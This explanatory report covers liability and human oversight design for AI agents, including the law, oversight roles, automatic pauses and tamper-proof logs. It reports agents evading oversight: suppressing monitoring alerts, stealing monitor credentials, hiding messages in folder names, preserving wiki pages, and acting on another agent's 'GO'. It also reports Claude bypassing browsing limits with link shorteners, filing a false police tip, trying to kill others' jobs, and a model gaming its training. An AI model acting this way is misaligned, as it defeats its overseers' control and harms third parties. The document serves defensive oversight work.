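The researchers should ask some of the human participants to manipulate the agents, since a trial with only well-meaning experts would make human posts look safer than they are. They should also keep every prompt and configuration file, so that they can tell when an agent acted on its owner's instructions. They should change only one rule at a time. Moltbook introduced its puzzle and relaxed its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so nobody can tell which change led to more spam.

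## Who is responsible when people only watch, and what the law requires

A member of the public who reads bad advice on an agent-only forum is not allowed to reply to it. If an agent follows the advice and damages a stranger's property, that reader is unlikely to have to pay. Legal responsibility mostly falls on people who had some control over what happened, and it is harder to assign when several owners and companies each had a little.

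### A flooded flat

Suppose Ruth has an agent that runs the devices in her flat, including a valve that shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak. The sensor keeps giving false alarms, so the agent looks for a solution on an agent-only forum. An agent belonging to Daniel, whom Ruth has never met, has posted that disabling the valve stops the alarms. Ruth's agent disables it. A plumber who reads the forum for amusement sees the exchange that afternoon, realises the danger and does nothing. That night, a hose on Ruth's washing machine bursts, and the water does $20,000 of damage to the flat below.

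The neighbour downstairs can't sue either agent, because the law treats software as a tool, not a person who can owe money. His lawyer would have to rely mostly on the ordinary rules about negligence and defective products, which differ between countries.

He would probably start with Ruth. To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Letting an agent that takes advice from strangers control a safety valve looks careless. His case would be stronger if Ruth's phone had shown her the valve was off, because she could have turned it back on. Never looking would not by itself protect her, since a court could ask what a careful owner would have checked.

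In California, Ruth could not defend herself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously either. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defense for people who developed, modified or used an AI system. She could still argue that she took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen the flood.

Daniel would be harder to sue. His agent posted advice for anyone to read, and somebody else's agent acted on it. A court might well find his connection to the flood too weak to hold him liable, unless he told his agent to post the advice or knew it was dangerous and left it up. To prove either, the neighbour would need Daniel's prompts and configuration file. He would also need to find Daniel, and most agents on Moltbook are not linked to a verified human.

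In the United States, the forum would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Congress passed it in 1996, long before AI agents had accounts. A court might treat the post as Daniel's, which would protect the forum, but the protection would be weaker if the forum's own instructions had led the agent to write it. In the EU, a website can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. A report from the plumber might have saved the flat, but it might not have changed the forum's legal position, because bad plumbing advice is not usually illegal.

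Since March 2026, Moltbook has tried to make users fully responsible for what their agents do through its terms. If Ruth tried to make such a forum pay part of the bill, it could point out that she had agreed to similar terms. Her neighbour never agreed to them, so they cannot take away any claim he has against the forum, but they also don't help him collect money from an owner nobody can identify.

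He might instead sue the company that developed the AI model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People who sue under it must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The neighbour could argue that an agent should never disable a safety device on a stranger's advice without asking its owner. The developer could reply that it sold a general-purpose model and that somebody else connected it to a valve. If the model was connected through free, open-source software written by volunteers, the directive may exempt them.

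The plumber faces the least legal risk. In American and English law, people generally have no duty to prevent harm to strangers that they did nothing to cause. Some European countries make it a crime not to help someone in serious danger, but these laws mainly cover threats to people rather than property. This would change if the forum paid the plumber to look for dangerous advice. Ignoring the post would then be a failure to do the job, and the neighbour could argue that the forum had taken on a duty to act.

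### Who ought to pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. People who accept this principle can still disagree about who could have most cheaply avoided an accident caused by an AI agent.

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Anat Lior, 2020) compares AI systems to employees. An employer has to pay for harm an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The argument for making an AI agent's owner pay in the same way is that the owner chooses its tasks, decides what it can access and benefits from its work. But an owner cannot inspect the model for hidden faults and may not have $20,000 to pay for the harm.

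In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for some harms without proof of carelessness, and pay extra damages when an accident could easily have become a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Developers decide how much to spend on safety, and he wants them to bear the risks they create. The usual objection is that a developer would also pay for foolish choices by owners it has never met.

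The case for holding platforms liable predates AI agents. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued that internet providers should bear some responsibility for computer viruses, because they control the gateway through which viruses spread, while virus writers are often hard to find. A forum has similar control, since it can delete a dangerous post before thousands of agents read it. However, a forum that was liable for every bad post might delete many harmless ones or shut down.

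In the flooded flat, Ruth could have avoided the damage most easily by not giving her agent control of the valve. But if thousands of agents running on the same model are disabling safety devices, it is easier for the developer to change the model once than for thousands of owners to each discover the problem. The forum is best placed to prevent harm when a single post is spreading and somebody has reported it. The party best placed to prevent the damage may therefore differ from one accident to the next, which is a reason to let courts divide the cost rather than always charge the same party.

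### The moral crumple zone

A person can be blamed for an accident involving an automated system even if they had only limited control over what the system did. Elish (2019) found this in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. The title compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

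John Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car as people in this position. The Uber car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

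Vasquez could have braked, and she should have been watching the road. But Uber gave her a job in which almost anyone's attention would eventually drift, and it was unfair that she alone faced criminal charges.

An overseer of AI agents can be in a worse position. Suppose a company makes Omar its "agent supervisor". He watches 40 agents, each of which takes about 50 actions an hour, so he has less than two seconds to check each one. If he sees a problem, he has to ask his manager to stop the agent. An agent then emails 3,000 customers' records to the wrong address. The company tells the customers that a trained employee was supervising the agent, and its investigation finds that the email was on his screen for four minutes.

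Omar could see the email but had little chance of noticing it and no authority to stop it. A stop button would have given him some power, but it would also have made him easier to blame, because the company could say he had failed to press it. To treat him fairly, the company would have to give him both the button and fewer agents to watch.

Ordinary readers of Moltbook are unlikely to end up in a moral crumple zone, because nobody has made them responsible for anything. Owners are more at risk of this, because the forum's terms make them responsible even if a prompt injection that the operators failed to remove has misled their agents. But owners chose to connect their agents and can disconnect them, so they have far more control than Omar.

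### What the EU requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, describes in some detail what people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. These systems include those used to choose job applicants or judge whether people can repay loans. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The five clauses below come from the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text. The example is an agent that ranks job applicants and sends out rejections.

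| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | With the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it to detect and address problems | Know that it often misreads foreign qualifications, and act when it rejects everyone who has one |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score does not prove an applicant is good |
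| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell whether a low score means a weak applicant or a missing page |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the agent without losing the applications it has not read |

With good training, someone who can only read the agent's logs could interpret its scores and stay aware of automation bias. They could detect a problem, as clause (a) requires, but not address it, and they would fail clauses (d) and (e) completely. The observer on the Feng scale does better because an emergency off-switch may satisfy clause (e), as long as the agent stops safely, but that observer still cannot reverse any rejection.

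A company might get round this by having one person read the logs and another override decisions. Article 14 seems to allow that, since it covers everyone assigned to oversight. It also requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a low-stakes system needs fewer controls. But it would be very hard to defend a hiring agent that nobody can override or stop.

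Clause (b) is the weakest of the five. It helps people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does not necessarily make them resist it. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an on-screen reminder might not have helped much.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the business that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, and it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

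If Omar were overseeing a high-risk system, his employer would probably be breaking this rule, because he has no authority to stop anything. Article 26 offers some protection against a moral crumple zone because it makes the employer responsible for giving the overseer real power. It does not guarantee that Omar will keep his job or that the customers will receive compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to help people claim damages for harm caused by AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

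None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

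### Which agents count as high-risk?

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of AI systems and models cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and has invited bids for work on evaluating how safe and secure they are.

An agent outside regulated products is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a purpose on the Act's list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Independence does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Writing software is not on the list, so Article 14 would not require anyone to be able to stop a software-writing agent, even if it could run for a week without supervision and delete a company's database.

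Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that deployers' duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Ruth would therefore have no duties under Article 26, whatever her agent did to the valve. The Act also exempts free, open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules, so the oversight duties probably don't cover much of what OpenClaw's users do at home.

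But general-purpose agents may still count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a provider that advertises an agent as suitable for almost anything would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently. Otherwise, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent ranking job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the rules, which could cover both providers of chatbots and agents and the businesses that use them.

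The draft guidelines would also close some loopholes. A provider could not avoid the rules just by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Nor could it avoid them by splitting a hiring agent into five smaller agents, since the authorities would assess them together. An employer that bought a general-purpose assistant and set it to rank applicants could take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can give a final interpretation of the law.

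*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The hiring agent's overseer, for example, may learn in January that the agent misreads foreign qualifications, but by June the agent may have developed a different fault. The paper recommends that providers start by listing everything an agent can do outside its own software, along with the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

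Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that companies following the code must specify who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who provides support and monitoring, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are relevant to what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when a team noticed agents using a message board but the people responsible for security incidents did not know about it.

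### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's approach is broader but voluntary. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. It also recommends requiring human approval before important steps, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and regularly checking whether human oversight still works.

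The EU's oversight duties depend mainly on what a system is for, while Singapore's advice on approval depends more on what the agent is about to do. Singapore's approach is better suited to the software agent that deletes a database, because the deletion is dangerous whatever the agent's official purpose. But Singapore's advice is not legally binding, as Article 14 will be once it applies.

American law has rules for a few of the problems agents cause. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by software agents can be valid if their actions are legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. An owner who merely watched her agent order 500 chairs may therefore have to pay for them. The Act does not settle who pays when an agent causes damage, such as a flooded flat. California's Assembly Bill 316 applies to harm, but it only removes one defence, so the injured person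 still has to prove their case.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It claims that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections that it uses in its public products, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that rogue machines were to blame.

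The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also cited OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

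Bonta relies on two fairly old kinds of law. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two OpenAI defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total only $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. The orders and the forfeited profits could matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

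The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its press release announcing the suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

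If they are, OpenAI could not easily shift the blame. It developed the models, set the agents their tasks and ran the test environment, so it held nearly all the roles that Ruth, Daniel, the forum and the model developer divide. A ruling against it could make companies monitor their own agents more carefully, but courts would still have to work out how to divide the damages when different people hold those roles.

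## How to design oversight roles for humans

An organisation that runs agents can decide who will watch them and who can stop them before an accident happens, whereas a court can only divide the cost afterwards. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that people cannot oversee agents unless builders deliberately give overseers ways to act. The right ways to act depend on the harm and how quickly it can happen.

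### From a list of harms to a rehearsal

Nobody could do Omar's job well, because he watches 40 agents and cannot stop any of them. To fix this, his employer could list the harms the agents might cause and estimate how long each would take. For each harm, the employer would then decide who or what could notice it and give someone the authority to stop it. Noticing, deciding and stopping must together take less time than the harm would take to occur.

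| Harm | Time to harm | Who or what notices | Who or what stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records go to the wrong address | Seconds | Software that checks every email before it leaves | The software holds the email until Omar decides |
| An agent deletes customers' files | 30 days, when the backups expire | A daily count of deletions | Omar pauses the agent and restores the files |
| Agents give customers wrong advice about refunds | Days | Omar, who reads 20 replies a day | Omar pauses every agent that handles refunds |

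If the company cannot fill in a row, it should not give its agents the power to cause that harm. Once the table is complete, the company should test it. For example, it could have an agent try to send invented customer records to an outside address on a Sunday, to see whether the software holds the email and whether anyone answers the alert.

It is difficult to list every harmful action an agent might take. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip, Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage, but nobody had told it not to fill in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude using link-shortening services to get round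 limits on its browsing tool, which few people would have thought to forbid. It is safer to list instead every way an agent can affect anything outside its workspace, and block each one until somebody has decided how to oversee it.

### Seven roles

One person can hold several of the roles below, but some combinations are unwise. For example, an auditor who also approves actions will be judging her own decisions.

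| Role | Reading | Asking | Flagging | Stopping | Approving | Setting rules | Posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reader | Public posts | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Auditor | All records | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Moderator | Posts and account histories | Yes | Yes | Forum accounts | Posts held for review | No | Official notices |
| Owner | Own agent's records | Own agent | Yes | Own agent | Own agent's actions | For own agent | No |
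| Duty officer | Alerts and the records behind them | Yes | Yes | Any agent or group | No | Emergency limits | No |
| Rule-setter | Incident reports and statistics | Yes | Yes | No | New types of agent | For everyone | No |
| Labelled participant | Public posts | Yes, in public | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, marked as human |

The roles also need different skills, information and amounts of time.

| Role | Skill and information | Time | Typical failure |
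|---|---|---|---|
| Public reader | Enough knowledge to recognise a problem, and an address for reports | Whatever they choose to give | Nobody is reading, or nobody answers the report |
| Auditor | Ability to trace an action through complete logs and instructions | Days per case | The records are incomplete |
| Moderator | Knowledge of common scams and of which accounts belong together | Hours a day | Removes posts while the agents keep writing |
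| Owner | Knowledge of the task and of everything the agent can reach | Minutes a day, plus prompt replies to alerts | Forgets the agent, or approves without reading |
| Duty officer | Ability to recognise a serious alert, and a list of all running agents | A whole shift without other work | Explains the alert away, or waits for permission |
| Rule-setter | Knowledge of the work, the law and past incidents | Days at first, then regular revisions | Leaves out a harm, or writes rules that no software enforces |
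| Labelled participant | Expertise in the subject, and knowledge of the agent's task | Minutes per reply | Agents ignore good advice or follow bad advice |

A moderator who can delete agents' pages also needs to be able to block accounts and contact whoever runs the agents, because deleting pages does not stop the agents that write them. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki to leave messages, and its administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. One agent then created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

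Every agent should therefore have a named owner. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older OpenAI paper, argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Naming an owner helps little if the owner never answers messages, so a forum could suspend any agent whose owner ignores a serious report.

### Which actions need prior approval?

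Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to judge from what the reviewer can see. Some actions are too dangerous to allow even with approval. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic says users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes four agents run by a cooperative that gives its members access to AI models. One agent, socialbot, writes posts for the social network Bluesky. The general manager must approve the exact draft of each post with a thumbs-up reaction before socialbot can publish it. If the manager approved only the topic, socialbot could still write something embarrassing about it.

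Nobody has to approve what the agents spend on AI models. Three of the four have a budget of $5 every 30 days, and the gateway that handles all their requests enforces it. A budget instruction in an agent's prompt would be weaker, because the agent could misread it or a prompt injection could override it.

The cooperative also sets different levels of permission. Only a person has full control of the machine. A steward agent called Inferencebot can enter the other agents' accounts, but it cannot install software or create users. The other three agents cannot enter one another's accounts or increase their own permissions. An attacker who took over socialbot could post nonsense but could not easily reach the other agents. Inferencebot is the weak point, because whoever controlled it could reach all the agents. The cooperative therefore lets it take instructions from only two accounts, in one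 private room.

On English Wikipedia, a bot needs approval for its whole task, not for each edit. Under the bot policy, the operator describes the task and how the bot will do it. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss the request and usually allow a short trial, then check the edits before approving the bot. The bot has its own account, which identifies its operator, and the operator must answer complaints. If the bot malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, any administrator can block it.

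This works well because editors can undo nearly everything a bot does to an article. It would work less well for payments, which are harder to undo. A trial also reveals less about an AI agent than about a conventional bot, because the bot follows the same code every time, while the agent may respond to its fifty-first page quite differently from the first fifty.

Whatever the arrangement, somebody should count the requests that reviewers receive. If there are too many to read in the time available, the organisation should limit what the agents can do, because telling people to read faster won't help. People who receive too many requests also write exceptions that are too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing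 anything.

### When should a pause be automatic?

American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. If the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally halts for 15 minutes. It halts again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during a panic whether the fall was serious enough to stop trading, and traders had time to find out what was happening.

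A badly chosen trigger can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if the market moved 5% and stopped it for the day at 7%. The rules ended trading early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended them. One explanation is that the limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market shut.

Agents need an automatic pause when they can do harm faster than a person can respond. An automatic pause also makes sense when it costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. For example, if a pause wastes $200 of work and would prevent a $50,000 loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.4%, even though almost all pauses near that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary.

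After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Models might learn to evade the classifier if training penalised only the misbehaviour it caught, so the company changed the version it uses in training.

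OpenAI's plan still relies partly on people. The company wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an experiment if nobody responded quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

An agent can be paused without ending its task. After auto mode has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is stuck or is trying one forbidden route after another, and the user may be able to tell which.

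### One agent or all of them?

Stopping one agent causes the least disruption, but a duty officer rarely knows at first how many are involved. A sensible rule is to stop every agent that shares the suspect's task, model or message channel, then release those that were not involved. OpenAI is developing tools that will let responders halt tests by type of work, type of agent or particular task.

Anthropic reports that it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the same day it found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. Stopping them was easy to justify because delaying a test does little harm. But a hospital that stopped all the agents that book its appointments could leave patients without care, so it would need staff who could take over the bookings by telephone.

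Shutting down an agent's program does not cancel its passwords, the subagents it has started or the jobs it has scheduled, so a stop has to cover these too. The off-switch must be on a system whose passwords the agents cannot read. At OpenAI, agents got hold of credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

Restarting a run needs as much care as stopping one. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The person who approves a restart should be able to explain what went wrong and what will prevent a recurrence, and preferably should not be waiting for the results.

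### What happens to half-finished work?

Stopping an agent can do harm. If an agent has taken $500 from one account but not yet paid it into another, a sudden stop leaves a customer without the money. Banks' databases avoid this by treating the two steps as a single transaction, so both happen or neither does. Designers can divide longer tasks into steps that an agent can finish or undo, with a checkpoint saved after each.

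In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to trick its training process. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the problem and lost three days of training instead of the whole run.

Duty officers need two controls, a pause and an emergency stop. The pause lets the agent finish its current step, save its work and list what remains. The emergency stop cuts off the agent's access immediately, even if that ruins the work. The emergency stop is better if the current step might be the harmful one, or if the agent might use the extra time to evade the pause. In either case, the organisation should copy the agent's workspace before cleaning it up, since an auditor will need the copy.

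Agents should not be able to stop or delete other people's work. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The auto mode classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

### How an agent can call a person

An agent needs a simple way to report that its task is impossible or that another agent is doing something wrong. The report should pause the affected work and go to a named person. It should explain what the agent wants to do, why it is asking and what will happen if nobody replies. Usually, the agent should not act until someone replies.

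OpenAI's agents had good reason to need help. In the hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents kept trying anyway. OpenAI now rewards models in training for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to check beforehand that each task is solvable, which should also reduce the number of calls for help.

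An agent that asks for approval must be able to tell who has answered. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Approval should therefore come through a channel where only authorised people can write. The Inference Cooperative's agents discard messages unread if they come from a room that is not on their list.

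### Keeping logs readable and safe

The software around an agent should write the log, because the agent may omit or falsify entries. The log should record actions as well as messages. OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names, so a log of their official conversations would have missed them. Each entry should include the time, the agent, its owner, the action, what the action affected and who approved it. A reviewer can then start with a short timeline and open the full record only where something looks odd.

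Agents should not be able to change or delete these entries. One way to ensure this is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new records but does not let agents edit old ones. The Inference Cooperative makes an encrypted backup of its agents' machine at another location every night. That protects against a broken disk, but an agent that misbehaved at noon would have hours to alter the evidence before the next backup. The cooperative also saves a nightly copy of Inferencebot's configuration, but Inferencebot holds the credentials for the system that stores it and may be able to alter that copy.

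### Redesigning an agent-only forum

Suppose a company runs a forum for 1,000 agents with different owners. How much human oversight the forum needs depends on what the agents can do there.

| Stakes | Is watching enough? | What the company adds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Yes, for the public | A report button, a part-time moderator and an off-switch | About an hour of reading a day, and agents that can do little except talk |
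| Shared code | No | Named owners, isolated testing, a waiting period, duty officers and labelled human posts | Reviewers' time, a rota for nights and weekends, and slower updates |
| Payments | No | Spending limits, owners' approval, automatic pauses and an outside auditor | Delayed payments, false alarms and the auditor's fees |

In the conversation-only forum, agents run on the company's servers and exchange plain text. They have no other tools and no access to private files or websites. The public can safely just watch, because an agent that believes a bad post can only write another post. Moltbook does not meet these conditions because its agents run on their owners' computers, where many can reach email and files.

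If each agent writes ten posts a day, the moderator has 10,000 to supervise. Reading a random 200 at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. A sample that size has an 87% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of posts, but only a 2% chance of including one particular bad post. The company can accept that 2% as long as a single post cannot do much damage. The larger drawback of this setup is that agents without tools are less useful and reveal less about how agents behave elsewhere.

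Once agents share programs, one post can infect hundreds of computers, so the company should approve each owner's agent for a particular task after a trial, much as Wikipedia does with bots. New programs would first run in an isolated environment, and other agents would have to wait a day before installing them. The wait gives people time to find malicious code, but it also delays urgent repairs unless a moderator can waive it.

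Suppose agents submit 50 programs a day and ten of them request internet access or passwords. Reviewing those ten for ten minutes each takes one person an hour and forty minutes a day. The company also needs a duty officer who can withdraw a program and stop every agent that has installed it. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. An on-call rota would cost less, but the response would be slower when someone has to be woken up.

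Labelled human posts are also worth their risks here, because a security engineer may recognise malicious code that the agents accept. The forum should check the engineer's identity and add the label itself. Agents should treat her posts as advice that cannot override their owners' instructions. The company would still have to remove people who used labelled posts to manipulate agents.

The company needs to limit how much money it can lose before anyone notices a problem with payments. Suppose its agents normally spend $20,000 a day in total. Each agent can spend up to $50 a day without asking, and its owner has to approve anything above that and any payment to a new recipient. If this produces 100 requests a day across 1,000 owners, each owner gets one every ten days on average, which leaves them time to read it properly.

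The limits would still allow the agents to lose $50,000 in a day without anyone's approval. The company could therefore pause all payments automatically if spending reached $3,000 in an hour. A sudden fault would then cost about $3,000, but a busy sale might also trigger the pause and annoy honest customers. Thieves could stay below that hourly threshold, so the auditor would also need to look for small, repeated losses.

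### How to tell whether a role works

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows how to measure whether reviewers notice trouble. An organisation can plant harmless faults among ordinary work and count how many of them reviewers catch. It needs to plant quite a few to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

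The people who build a monitor should not see the test beforehand. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that its auto mode classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Organisations should repeat old tests as well as add new ones, because a fix can make a monitor miss attacks it used to catch.

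Rehearsals can measure how long it takes to stop an agent, as long as the clock starts when the problem begins, not when someone notices it. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute contained an OpenAI model's unsanctioned activity in July 2026 within roughly an hour of detecting it. That is quick, but the figure excludes the time before detection. Averages can also hide the worst case. If nine rehearsals take ten minutes each and the tenth takes five hours, the average is only 39 minutes, even though the tenth would have ended badly.

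The organisation should count false alarms per reviewer. Forty alerts in a shift, at ten minutes each, take six hours and forty minutes, and tired reviewers may start dismissing real problems. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flawed training environments as false alarms, so the models kept training in them. A second person should recheck a sample of dismissed alerts to find out how often reviewers dismiss real problems.

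The three measures need to be read together. A duty officer who stops every agent at the slightest doubt will catch every planted fault quickly, but will raise so many false alarms that nobody can get any work done.

If the results are not good enough given the possible harm, the organisation can hire more people, automate the pause or take the dangerous power away from its agents. Anthropic chose the last option in October 2026, when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, the company will keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Until then, Anthropic cannot test how its models behave on live websites, but the restriction also prevents the models from sending the police another false tip during a test.
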